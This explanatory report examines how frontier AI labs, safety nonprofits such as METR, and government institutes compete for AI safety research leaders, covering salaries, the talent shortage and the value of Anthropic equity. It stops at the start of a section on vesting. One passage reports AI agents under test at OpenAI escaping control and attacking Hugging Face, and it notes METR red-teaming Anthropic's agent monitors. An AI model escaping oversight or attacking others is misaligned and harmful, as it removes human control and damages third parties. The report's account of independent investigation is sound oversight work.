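# Competition between frontier AI labs and safety nonprofits for experienced research leaders

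## What a research leader does and why the supply is short

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and what might prevent it. Three kinds of employer compete for people who can lead it. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Safety nonprofits are independent charitable organisations that mainly do AI safety research or evaluation. Examples include Redwood Research and METR, which tests frontier models and reviews their developers' claims about risk. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), are public bodies that study or test advanced AI.

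Research leaders are experienced people who direct or manage the research of others. The term covers two jobs. A research lead is a senior researcher who chooses the questions, supervises the science and is responsible for a team's results. A research manager plans work, coaches researchers and removes obstacles for them, without necessarily directing the science. Job titles match these definitions only loosely. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months*, an essay by someone new to the work, warns that "research manager" means different things in different places.

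Only the labs, among the three employers, can pay in shares, and much of the competition depends on that, so some terms need defining first. Cash pay is salary and cash bonus. Equity is ownership in a company that an employee receives as part of pay. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the company grants the option. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share once stated conditions are met. Equity vests when the employee has earned it, usually by staying for a set period, and an employee who leaves normally loses whatever is unvested. Someone who resigns after one year with 400 RSUs vesting evenly over four years keeps 100 and forfeits 300. A tender offer is an organised purchase of shares from their holders, which private companies often use to let staff sell. A lock-up is a temporary limit on selling after a company lists on a stock market.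 The cost of leaving is the pay and unvested equity a person gives up by moving, less what the new employer offers.

### One project and the people who ran it

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues what developers disclose about 30 AI agents, products that carry out long tasks with little human involvement. It records 45 items of information on each agent. Leon Staufer led the project on a stipend from MATS, a training programme that pairs newer AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. He developed the method, ran the data collection and coordinated the annotators. Stephen Casper of MIT and Noam Kolt of the Hebrew University supervised, helped to shape the idea and the method, and co-wrote the paper. According to the acknowledgements, Keivan Navaie, a MATS research manager, provided organisational and research support.

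Casper and Kolt were the research leads here, in the sense defined above, even though Staufer ran the project. The paper does not record who made which of the team's decisions. The team chose to cover fewer systems in more depth than the first edition of the index, which Casper also led. It defined an agent as, among other things, a product that can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, and it used criteria of that kind to cut 95 candidates to 30. It chose to record only public information and to run no tests of its own. It also separated "none found", where a search turned up nothing, from "none", where the team could confirm that nothing existed.

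The result depends on these choices. The best-known finding is that 135 of 240 safety-related fields had no public information. That count would have meant very little if the team had picked the wrong fields or treated an unpublished safety test as one that never took place, however carefully the seven annotators filled in the table. Someone has to know in advance which table is worth filling in, and defend it afterwards to companies that dislike their entries.

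The index also took a lot of organising. Each annotator took a category of fields across all the agents, a second annotator checked every entry, and the team discussed the 37 fields on which people disagreed. It gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Academic publishing names these two sorts of responsibility separately. NISO's *CRediT, Contributor Roles Taxonomy* (2022), a standard list of the ways people contribute to a paper, defines supervision as "oversight and leadership responsibility" for planning and carrying out research, and project administration as "management and coordination responsibility" for the same work. One person can hold both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists Stephen Barrett under both roles and also lists Ben R. Smith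 under project administration.

At MATS, the mentor and the participant meet for 30 minutes a week by default and discuss only the research, according to *What I like about MATS and research management*, an essay by one of its London research managers. The research manager handles everything else, including goals, job applications, conflicts between people and even sleep. In *About my Job*, another London manager, who has since left for AISI, describes meeting each researcher for about half an hour a week, then spending roughly an hour reviewing drafts, refining notes for the mentor and sorting out logistics. This manager writes that the job also involves pushing back, because too much support and too little criticism early on can steer a researcher into uninformative experiments.

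Suppose a new nonprofit has a grant and eight bright junior researchers. If it has no research lead, it can spend the money, but nobody on the staff can say with authority which experiment is worth three months or when to abandon one. If it has a lead but no manager, the lead must also manage the researchers. The London manager's figure of an hour and a half per researcher each week comes to 12 hours for eight juniors. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research nonprofit, guesses two to three hours per researcher in its job notice *Open Position*, which comes to 16 to 24 hours. Management would therefore take between about a third and more than half of the lead's working week.

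A manager can give the research lead those hours back but usually cannot take the lead's place, so money and junior staff are not enough to start an organisation.

### The evidence for a shortage

The most direct evidence comes from interviews by John Teichman of the training programme MATS. In the last quarter of 2025 he spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from labs, nonprofits, think tanks, for-profit safety organisations and government bodies. The technical organisations reported a shortage of senior people who can supervise. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality drops, and beyond that point extra funding does not help.

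Organisations respond by hiring very selectively. They look for people who need almost no supervision. Because a bad hire would use up the little supervision they have, they rely on having worked with the candidate or on the word of a colleague they trust. They give little weight to ordinary academic references (one complaint was that every professor calls their students brilliant). But researchers usually learn to work unsupervised by first working under somebody. An employer that hires only researchers who already have this experience leaves the training to others, and a shortage of supervisors in one year then leads to another a few years later.

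However, when the study was done, the technical organisations most wanted "iterators", MATS's word for researchers who quickly carry out experiments on an existing agenda. Agenda-setters, or "connectors", came second, although a majority of the technical organisations expected them to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the day-to-day execution. MATS's reply to a reader's comment on the study suggests that this is because most organisations begin with one connector who has a new agenda, and everyone else iterates. If so, the shortage of agenda-setters limits how many new organisations can start, while the shortage of supervisors limits how large existing ones can grow. Supervision is not always the obstacle, though, as some of the larger organisations in the study had the capacity to take on more people but were prevented by internal rules on headcount.

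MATS acknowledges that the study is a synthesis of interview impressions, and it doesn't report how many of the 23 raised any particular problem. It conducted few governance interviews, chose the organisations according to its own understanding of the field, and had not formally checked how well its similar 2024 report held up. MATS also has an interest in the findings because it runs the kind of fellowship that it says plays a crucial part in hiring. The finding is still plausible because it fits the arithmetic of supervision reasonably well, but the study provides no estimate of how many research leaders are missing.

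*The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, a short January 2026 account by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives two reasons why research manager posts are hard to fill. The work requires some familiarity with safety research, interpersonal skill and management experience, a combination few people have. And the people who care most about AI safety generally want to do research themselves. 80,000 Hours adds that a great research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the work well.

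Some evidence supports that last claim. The London manager who moved to AISI had spent ten years as a technical product manager in financial services, and found that the job required a broad grasp of the research landscape but not always a deep technical understanding of each project. Employers seem to agree, at least for entry-level roles, since MATS's *Research Manager* advertisement asks for two to five years of experience, which may be in management, research, governance or mentoring. Those who move up to the post in MATS's *Senior Research Manager* advertisement start by leading three or four other managers. Nonprofits can therefore recruit managers from well beyond AI safety and train them, which is one way they compete. This does not work for research leads, because a good executive coach, for example, would not know what a safety nonprofit should study.

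In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) collected every post and document she could find on hiring in the field from roughly the previous three years. She accepts that technical research lacks senior people who could mentor juniors, and that research managers are particularly hard to find. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 juniors to finish research fellowships in 2026 alone. She is more cautious about leaders and founders. Her intuition is that the field is short of them, and she had heard of a few organisations that struggled for a long time to hire a leader, but she found no systematic data either way.

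She also warns that her review relies heavily on a few prolific sources, especially MATS and its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, and, on grantmaking, staff at the funder Coefficient Giving. Kidd gave direction and editorial support to the MATS interview study and commented on Zurek's draft, and the 80,000 Hours account reports a conversation with him. 80,000 Hours does write that his views match what it hears from other leaders in the field, and Zurek cites research by BlueDot, a training organisation, that supports the same view on senior researchers. Still, because all three documents draw on Kidd, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent surveys would be.

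Zurek suggests one reason why better data may be hard to get. When an organisation cannot find a new leader, a researcher may take the job out of duty, so a count of vacancies would miss the shortage. Records of how long searches took, whom employers approached and why candidates declined would be more useful. They would also help to distinguish a shortage of able people from a shortage of able people willing to accept the terms on offer. The interviews with employers do not make this distinction, which matters a great deal to a nonprofit bidding against a lab.

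### New work for independent leaders in 2026

Demand for independent research leaders grew during 2026 because outsiders took on more of the checking of frontier labs. METR's *Featured Research* page gives an idea of the pace. In March, METR published the results of red-teaming (deliberately trying to defeat) Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents. In May, it published its own Frontier Risk Report and a review of part of an Anthropic risk report, and in August it published an investigation at OpenAI.

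Much of this is work for senior people. METR's *Review of Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assessed an argument about catastrophic risk from a model that automates research and development. A junior engineer can rerun a benchmark, but deciding whether a company's case for safety is sound, and signing the verdict, takes the kind of judgement that research leads are hired for.

The August investigation followed an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI (2026) announced that it was working with METR and Redwood Research on a third-party assessment of the models' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents the findings of two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist, who worked on OpenAI's premises over a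 total of six days. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that these findings came out on the same day as OpenAI's own. Even this short investigation took Redwood's chief scientist away from running Redwood's research, both for the days at OpenAI and for the days spent writing up the results.

METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to examine the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later used his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. An evaluator who works inside a lab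 for months needs to be senior enough to know what to ask for and to notice when an answer is incomplete, but many of the people with that experience already work for the labs.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, so doing more of them does not bring in more money for hiring. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have, however, given it access to models and free use of them. The policy protects METR's independence, but it also means that METR, which already has difficulty hiring, must pay additional research leaders with money from sources other than the companies that want their time.

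## Salaries at labs, nonprofits and government institutes

Safety nonprofits cannot offer shares, but they can try to match the labs' salaries. METR now advertises salaries above the usual range in the labs' European offices, while government institutes pay far less. Most of these figures are for senior technical staff in general, so they are only indirect evidence about research leaders. The exception is METR, which has advertised posts for people who lead research teams.

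In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) compared base salaries as part of their argument that the European Union lacks the staff to enforce its AI Act on AI agents. For the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, they used the Commission's official salary grades. For AISI, they used civil service pay bands and the ranges on its careers website. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, they calculated average bands from Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, where employees report their pay. They converted all figures to US dollars and left out equity. METR (2026) has advertised a higher range than they give for it, so the table includes both.

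| Employer | Role | Place | Date | Base pay (US$) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Senior technical | Brussels | 2024 pay update | 52,000–109,000 | Gardhouse and colleagues |
| AISI | Senior technical | London | 2026 paper | 126,000–175,000 | Gardhouse and colleagues |
| METR | Technical, such as research engineer | Berkeley | 2026 paper | 200,000–340,000 | Gardhouse and colleagues |
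| METR | Member of technical staff | Berkeley | March 2026 posting | 285,548–503,116 | METR |
| Four AI companies | Senior technical | Mainly London, Dublin and Munich | 2026 paper | 241,000–422,000, some above 724,000 | Gardhouse and colleagues |
| EU AI Office | Policy and legal | Brussels | 2024 pay update | 52,000–109,000 | Gardhouse and colleagues |
| AISI | Policy | London | 2026 paper | 49,000–74,000 | Gardhouse and colleagues |
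| AISI | Legal | London | 2026 paper | 58,000–101,000 | Gardhouse and colleagues |
| Four AI companies | Policy and legal | European offices | 2026 paper | About 199,000–290,000 | Gardhouse and colleagues |

### The gap between public bodies and the labs

For technical staff, the highest salary at AISI is $66,000 below the bottom of the labs' usual range. A research lead in a lab's London office who earns $422,000, the top of that range, would take a 59% pay cut by moving to the top of AISI's range and a 74% cut by moving to the top of the EU AI Office's. METR's highest advertised salary would pay this person about $81,000 more, although the job is in California.

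AISI pays its technical staff about two and a half times what it pays its policy staff, so Britain seems to have found a way to pay more for scarce technical skills within a civil service. The EU AI Office has one pay range for everybody, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that its pay falls short even of other public institutions. AISI's approach does less for people who lead policy research. Labs pay their policy and legal staff about four times what AISI pays its policy staff, a proportionally wider gap than for technical staff.

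Higher pay would not solve all of the EU office's problems. According to reporting that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, slow recruitment, internal paperwork and pressure to balance nationalities have made it harder to fill posts, including leadership roles. The office had about 125 staff in late 2025 against a target of 140, but that total includes lawyers, economists and operations staff in six units, so it is a poor measure of whether the office has the senior technical people it wants. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models thought the office was too small and proposed 100 staff for the AI safety unit alone. National governments need similar people at the same time, and a German draft law proposed 100 posts for that country's own authority.

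### METR's pay since 2024

*Regulating AI Agents* gives a salary range of $200,000 to $340,000 for METR, but it cites no source, and the range matches none of the METR advertisements in the next table. The range is also too low for 2026, since METR's lowest advertised salary for technical staff is now above the range's midpoint of $270,000.

Most of the history comes from METR's own site and job feed. Job boards have copies of several other METR advertisements, including *Research Workstream Lead* from about November 2025 and *Member of Technical Staff, Research* from March 2026. Another copy, of *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, gives the salary range current in August 2026. All the jobs are in Berkeley, though METR has accepted hybrid or remote work for some.

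| Date | Role | Base pay (US$) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Research scientist | 158,000–365,000 | METR |
| 2024 | Research engineer | 180,000–420,000 | METR |
| 2024 | Leader of a team that builds evaluations | 209,000–555,000 | METR |
| April 2025 | Machine learning research engineer or scientist | 158,000–276,000 | METR |
| About November 2025 | Research workstream lead | 250,000–450,000 | METR, job-board copy |
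| March 2026 | Researcher or research stream lead | 250,000–450,000 | METR, job-board copy |
| March 2026 posting, as it stood in June | Member of technical staff | 285,548–503,116 | METR |
| August 2026 | Member of technical staff, evaluation execution | 286,000–503,000 | METR, job-board copy |

METR probably last raised its salary range between about 20 March and June 2026. A job-board copy of its *Member of Technical Staff* advertisement shows the higher range with a posting date of 10 March, but a copy of the researcher advertisement from about ten days later still shows $250,000 to $450,000. METR probably updated the range without changing the original posting date.

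For researchers, the bottom of the salary range rose 81% between the 2024 scientist advertisement and the 2026 posting, and the top rose 38%. The two jobs are not identical, and the top of the range dipped in 2025.

The change for research leaders is less clear. The lowest salary METR advertised for someone leading a team rose from $209,000 to $285,548, but the highest fell from $555,000 to $503,116. In 2026 METR also merged applications for researchers and stream leads into one advertisement, with a single salary range for both. It says it is open to "paying much higher than this stated range" for very experienced and exceptional researchers, so a strong candidate to lead a team might earn more than $503,116, though METR doesn't give a limit.

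### Why the ranges are hard to compare

METR's 2026 range is 18 to 19% above the labs' European range at both ends. But METR is in the San Francisco Bay Area, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, so this gap doesn't show that METR pays more than a lab would pay the same person. Someone weighing METR against a lab job in San Francisco needs to know the lab's San Francisco salary. On its *Careers* page, METR promises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs", which is the right comparison, but this is a recruiter's claim and the page gives no numbers to support it. The European figures are more useful to a researcher in London choosing between a lab and AISI, because both jobs are in the same city.

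A bigger problem is that these figures are not specific to research leaders. The EU AI Office's range is the same for technical, policy and legal staff, so it looks like a general pay scale, and someone who runs a research programme is unlikely to earn $52,000. The lab figures are for "senior technical experts", who can include people who manage nobody and work on products instead of safety. Some of the roles above $724,000 may be management jobs, but Gardhouse and colleagues do not identify them. A lab safety manager's salary could be anywhere in the lab range or above it.

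METR's salary range is broad too. In June 2026 it was also advertising for an infrastructure engineer with at least eight years' experience, at $285,548 to $428,581. The minimum salary is the same as for a researcher. A single figure for "METR pay" therefore mixes the salaries of infrastructure engineers with those of people who decide what a team should study.

Advertised salaries can also differ from what employers actually pay. Government salaries follow civil service pay scales fairly closely, so the government figures are probably close to real salaries. METR can pay above its advertised range, and the advertisement doesn't show how often it does. The lab figures are closer to actual pay because they come from employees, but employees choose whether to report and may overstate their seniority. US nonprofits' annual tax filings would be better evidence, since they disclose what the best-paid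 staff received, but they appear long after the year they cover and so miss recent increases.

All of these figures also leave out cash bonuses, so the table understates the offer of any lab that pays its managers large ones. But METR matches retirement contributions in full up to 8% of salary, which is worth up to about $22,800 a year at the bottom of its 2026 range.

### Why METR cannot fill its posts

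METR still cannot hire as many people as it wants at these salaries. Business Insider interviewed its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI. According to a Chinese account of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) (the title begins "can't hire even at $500,000 a year"), Barnes said that METR had been able to raise the money it needed and would ideally grow to many times its size, but that the supply of people limited it. METR then had about 35 staff. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* summarizes her view in the same way.

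METR's finances support her point about money. It has since secured commitments of about $71 million over six months, according to Business Standard. Paying all 35 staff METR's highest advertised salary would cost about $17.6 million a year, so the new commitments would cover four years. METR has other costs, including the computing power to run evaluations, but it could still afford to pay several research leaders much more than it does now.

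It is harder to know why the people are missing. Three explanations are possible, and each would leave a different trace in METR's hiring records:

- If salary is the obstacle, METR makes offers that candidates decline, and more of them accept when it raises the salary.
- If equity is the obstacle, candidates also decline, but a rise of a few tens of thousands of dollars changes few minds, because they are comparing METR's salary with a lab's whole package.
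- If few people qualify at any price, most applicants fail before METR makes them an offer.

METR is well placed to tell these apart because it knows the stage at which it loses candidates. Its hiring process can include a coding screen, work tests, interviews and a trial of about two days in the office. Barnes's reported remarks do not include that detail.

The salary explanation doesn't fit METR's recent experience well. METR raised both ends of its researcher salary range by 12 to 14% during 2026 and was still short of people in the summer. This is weak evidence, because the raise was modest and a search for a senior person can take months. METR's stated willingness to pay well above the range for exceptional people is stronger evidence, because METR could have offered its top candidates more if a bigger salary were all it took to hire them. It may have held back because paying a newcomer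 far more than existing staff causes trouble, but it would then be choosing not to spend money it has.

Equity may well explain part of the shortage. METR's general notice for people interested in future jobs, in the same job feed, describes its pay as competitive with Bay Area technology jobs "excluding equity". A candidate who is happy with METR's salary could still give up a lot of money by choosing it over a lab, depending on what the lab's shares are worth.

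The case for a real shortage of talent depends on which job METR is trying to fill. By June its main advertisement was primarily for people to run evaluations, and it emphasized execution and software engineering much more than research science. Many people in the technology industry can do demanding engineering work. If METR struggles to hire them at $286,000 to $503,000, the likely causes are its high standards and competition from other employers, rather than a shortage of engineers. Business Insider's headline salary is for this kind of work, so its report is mostly evidence about technical staff and only partly about research leaders.

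Scarcity is more plausible among research leaders. In the March 2026 advertisement, METR sought a lead for its alignment stream, which studies whether a model that could cause a catastrophe would be likely to do so. It wanted someone who could "set a compelling and coherent research agenda for a team", had experience hiring and developing researchers, and could judge work across a range of technical problems. METR planned to find the lead before hiring researchers for the stream, so one missing leader could delay several other hires. MATS heard about the same pattern from employers across the field.

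The shortage also looks larger because Barnes wants METR to be many times its present size, which would leave it short of people even if recruitment were going quite well. METR does seem to be growing, as Gardhouse and colleagues put its staff at 30 and Business Insider reported 35. Barnes also told Business Insider that there was far more work than METR could cover, and that governments, companies and even religious groups had asked it for help. The shortage is partly due to demand for METR's work rising faster than any careful employer could recruit.

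The evidence suggests that a somewhat higher salary would not bring METR many more research leaders. It doesn't show whether the labs' shares or a shortage of qualified people is the bigger obstacle. Both could make the same job hard to fill, for example if only 50 people in the world could do it and 40 of them hold valuable lab shares.

METR's experience is also a poor guide to employers with less money. A nonprofit with an annual budget of $1 million would spend half of it on one research lead at METR's top salary. A government institute may have the money but not be allowed to exceed its pay bands. For these employers, salary itself remains an obstacle, and a candidate willing to give up lab shares may still be unable to accept a 59% pay cut.

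## What lab equity adds to pay

A nonprofit that matches a lab's salary still cannot offer shares, because a charity has no owners. It can pay cash bonuses, but it must raise the money for them first. A lab can issue new shares at the expense of its existing shareholders, who each then own a slightly smaller part of the company. At Anthropic, shares have been worth far more than salary to some employees and much less to others, mainly depending on when they joined.

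### How an award becomes pay

An employer can set an equity award as a number of shares or as a sum of money. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), Anthropic took the first approach with Krishna Rao, granting him 14 million options with an exercise price (the price at which he can buy each share) of $1.30 when he became its chief financial officer in 2024. An employer that starts from a sum of money divides it by the current share price, so a $1 million grant is 100,000 shares at $10 each but 10,000 at $100.

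After the grant, the number of shares stays the same while the price changes. Suppose an employee receives 100,000 RSUs when the share price is $10. If the price doubles, the award is worth $2 million, and if it halves, $500,000. With 100,000 options at an exercise price of $10, the employee gains only the amount by which the share price exceeds $10. That comes to $1 million if the price doubles and nothing if it halves. These amounts are before tax and assume that the whole award vests.

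### What Anthropic's filing adds up to

The best evidence on lab equity is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares on 19 November.

At 30 June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding options had an intrinsic value of $98.2 billion and an average exercise price of $2.89, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Intrinsic value is the gain holders would make if they could exercise all their options and sell the shares at that day's estimated value. About half of the total came from vested options.

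By 30 September the total had risen by $21 billion to $119 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The average exercise price was almost unchanged at $2.91, so most of the increase probably came from a higher share value. Anthropic then set its listing price at $83, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). At that price, the 1.77 billion options in the final prospectus had an intrinsic value of about $142 billion.

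Stock-based pay expense is based on the estimated value of an award on the date the company makes it. Accountants spread that cost over the period in which the employee earns the award, and they do not normally raise it when the share price goes up. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic's expense was $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the $286 million of a year earlier. The expense for all of 2025 was $1.2 billion.

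In June 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received 992,500 options at an exercise price of $2.38. The prospectus reports them as $4.03 million of his 2025 pay, but their intrinsic value at the listing price was about $80 million.

The expense also leaves out Anthropic's RSUs, a large part of what it had promised its staff. These vest only if the employee stays, usually for four years, and the company's registration statement takes effect. Anthropic did not consider the second condition probable at 30 June, so it had recorded no expense for them by then. If it had listed that day, it would have recorded $2.9 billion at once, with another $23.7 billion still to recognise.

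### Why an average per employee misleads

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024. Dividing June's intrinsic value by the September headcount gives $18.5 million per employee, and dividing the expense for the first half of 2026 by the same headcount gives about $415,000. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) counts options and RSUs together at the listing price and gets $43.9 million per employee, but warns that this average describes no individual employee. A typical safety researcher's pay could be far from all of these figures.

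The $18.5 million average divides more than five years of awards equally among everyone now on the payroll, although some of those awards belong to people who have left. It also omits shares that employees obtained by exercising options earlier, which could be a large part of an early employee's wealth. The average combines awards from several years with all the growth in the share price since then, so it isn't a measure of annual pay.

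The larger problem is that early employees hold most of the gains. An Anthropic share was worth $17.66 by the end of 2025, and the company set that as the exercise price for options it gave Rao in February 2026, according to a second Financial Express article. The average exercise price of all outstanding options is only $2.91, so at most about a sixth of them can have a price as high as Rao's, even if the rest cost nothing to exercise. Most of the options must therefore date from before 2026. But headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, so at least three in five employees had joined within that year.

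Outside estimates also suggest a very uneven distribution. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that 598 employees other than the founders would each hold at least $100 million after the listing. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that roughly 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million in vested equity. Sacra's figures imply median vested equity of around $1 million, not counting unvested awards. Both firms rely on models of hiring, vesting and past share sales. Reuters, which wrote the Business Times report, could not verify their estimates.

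The average based on expense understates many people's equity because it values each award at the date it was made and omits restricted stock units (RSUs), which matter most for recent hires. Anthropic's board approved about 91 million more RSUs, worth $5.8 billion, after 30 June 2026, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026).

### Two research leads with equal grants

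Two hypothetical research leads each join Anthropic with a $1 million equity grant. One joins in 2023 and receives options, while the other joins in the second half of 2026 and receives RSUs. Both stay until their awards vest and value them at the listing price of $83.

Anthropic split each share into ten on 17 September 2026, so a price of $5.20 before that date is equivalent to $0.52 now. All prices here are adjusted for the split.

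The filing's closest figure to a 2023 share price is $0.52, the average exercise price of the options outstanding at the end of that year. At that price, $1 million comes to about 1.92 million options. Each gains $82.48 at listing, or $158.6 million in total. For the 2026 joiner, the $5.8 billion of RSUs approved after June implies a price of about $64, so $1 million comes to 15,625 RSUs, which are worth $1.3 million at listing. The 2023 joiner ends up with about 122 times as much as the 2026 joiner.

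The table repeats the calculation for other documented prices. It assumes that the lab converts dollars into options at the exercise price, and it deducts the cost of exercising them.

| When the lead joined | Price used (US$) | Award for $1 million | Value at $83 a share | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.52 | 1,923,000 options | $158.6 million | The Business Times |
| 2024 | 1.30 | 769,000 options | $62.8 million | The Business Times |
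| June 2025 | 2.38 | 420,000 options | $33.9 million | Financial Express |
| February 2026 | 17.66 | 57,000 options | $3.7 million | Financial Express |
| After June 2026 | About 64 | 15,600 RSUs | $1.3 million | Protos |

The figure for 2023 is the least certain. The $0.52 average includes options from earlier years, when prices may have been lower, so someone who joined late in 2023 may have had a higher exercise price. Exercise prices can also be well below what investors pay. In March 2025 investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share, but the options Amodei received three months later had an exercise price of $2.38. A lab that converted a dollar amount into options at the investors' price would grant less than half as many as one that used the exercise price.

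A more conservative version of the example allows for both problems. Suppose that the 2023 joiner's exercise price was $1.30, the average for 2024, and that Anthropic converted the grant at $3 a share. The lead would receive about 333,000 options and gain $27 million, which is still 21 times the 2026 joiner's gain. The exact multiple is uncertain, but joining early makes a large difference.

The choice between options and RSUs matters much less. If the 2023 joiner had received RSUs at $0.52, they would be worth $159.6 million, only $1 million more than the options. The result doesn't depend much on the listing price either. The shares reached $115.10 on the first day of trading, which would raise the value of both awards by about 39%. If the price fell to $40, the 2026 joiner's award would be worth $625,000, well below the amount promised, while the 2023 joiner would still have a gain of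 about $76 million.

Rao's pay is a real example, although he is a finance executive and not a research leader. His 2024 options covered shares worth $18.2 million at the exercise price. In February 2026 he received another 1.12 million options and 1.86 million RSUs, which together covered about $52.7 million of shares at $17.66 each, nearly three times as much. At the listing price, however, the 2026 award was worth about $228 million, a fifth of the $1.14 billion gain on the 2024 options.

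Joining early can matter more than seniority. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised for an administrative business partner to manage calendars and expenses, at a salary of $140,000 to $190,000, and described equity as "a major component of the total compensation". The advertisement did not give the size of the award, but an award of $100,000 at the average 2024 exercise price would have gained $6.3 million by the listing, nearly five times the value of the late-2026 research lead's award. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, told Reuters that early junior staff should do better than senior people who joined just before the listing.

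### What a nonprofit would have to match

If a nonprofit matches the lab's salary, as METR says it aims to do, the remaining gap in pay is the equity. The 2026 joiner's award is worth about $325,000 a year over four years at the listing price, or 65% of METR's highest advertised salary. METR could afford to pay several research leads that much extra, but a small nonprofit could not.

The gain for the person who joined in 2023 comes to nearly $40 million a year over the same period, more than twice what it would cost METR to pay every employee its highest advertised salary. No safety nonprofit could plausibly match that for even one person.

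But a nonprofit recruiting now doesn't have to match that gain, because most of a four-year award from 2023 has already vested and the lead can keep the vested part after leaving. The nonprofit has to compete with what the lead would earn by staying, including any later awards that have not vested. For somebody who doesn't yet work at a lab, it has to compete with a new grant. The $158.6 million therefore explains an early employee's wealth much better than it predicts what a lab will offer that person next year.

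The two research leads also received equal offers. In 2023, a candidate who chose a nonprofit over Anthropic turned down $250,000 a year in shares that might have become worthless. That choice seems far more expensive after the listing than it did at the time. Judging it in hindsight also means looking at a company whose shares rose, when the same candidate might have joined a start-up that failed.

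A candidate in late 2026 can still hope for further growth, but not another rise of about 160-fold, like the one from $0.52 to $83. Reuters put Anthropic's value at up to $1.4 trillion at the listing price, so a rise of that size would make the company worth more than $220 trillion, well above the world's annual economic output. The shares could still double or triple, and a candidate who expects this will value a $1 million grant at more than $1 million.

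Labs can also offer larger grants. The $5.8 billion of RSUs approved after June average about $1.1 million per employee. Anthropic surely didn't divide them equally, but the average suggests that $1 million is a reasonable assumption for a research lead, and some leads may receive several times as much. But Anthropic would have had to grant a late-2026 joiner about $122 million of RSUs to match the value of the 2023 joiner's equity at listing. Differences in grant size can change the pay gap with a nonprofit by a few million dollars, perhaps more, but for people who joined before 2025, the rise in the share price usually matters much more.

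### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI spent $4.4 billion on stock-based pay in one year, more than five times the previous year's figure, according to Muppidi and Mascarenhas in *AI Investors’ Dilution Dilemma; Dueling Open Letters for Maguire*. The year was probably 2024. Muppidi adds in *OpenAI’s Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars* that OpenAI told its investors about the increase and signalled that it would raise pay for some staff after Meta hired away several of its researchers.

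The increase shows how a lab can respond to a rival without first finding the same amount of cash. But like Anthropic's figure, the $4.4 billion is an accounting expense for the whole company, so it doesn't show how much went to new hires, how much to people OpenAI feared losing, or what any of them eventually gained.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose shares are publicly traded. A research lead who receives these shares can look up their price and can normally sell them soon after they vest. This makes an award easier to compare with a nonprofit's salary, because the candidate doesn't have to guess what a private company will be worth or when it will list.

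Joining date still matters at Google DeepMind, because Alphabet's share price also changes. But Alphabet was already very large when the present competition for AI researchers began, so its shares had much less room for the growth that Anthropic's early staff saw. Anthropic's share price rose almost 15-fold between March 2025 and its listing. Alphabet, already worth trillions of dollars, would have to be worth tens of trillions for its employees to see the same gain. Alphabet's total stock-based pay is also a poor guide to pay at Google DeepMind, because it covers all of Alphabet's businesses, including advertising and cloud computing.

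There are no separate public figures for safety leaders' equity at any of these labs, and Anthropic's totals combine safety researchers with engineers, salespeople and administrators. The holdings of Chris Olah, a prominent safety researcher who works on turning neural networks into algorithms that people can understand, are public because he co-founded Anthropic. He holds 242.9 million shares, according to Mint's *IPO*. They were worth about $20 billion at the listing price. A founder's stake doesn't indicate how much equity someone hired later to run a safety team would receive. For that person, the grant date would be a better indication than the job title.

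## How unvested equity and contract terms keep senior staff in place

People who leave a lab normally lose their unvested equity. Two research leads with the same total award can therefore give up very different amounts by leaving for a nonprofit, depending on how much of each award has vested.

### How an award vests

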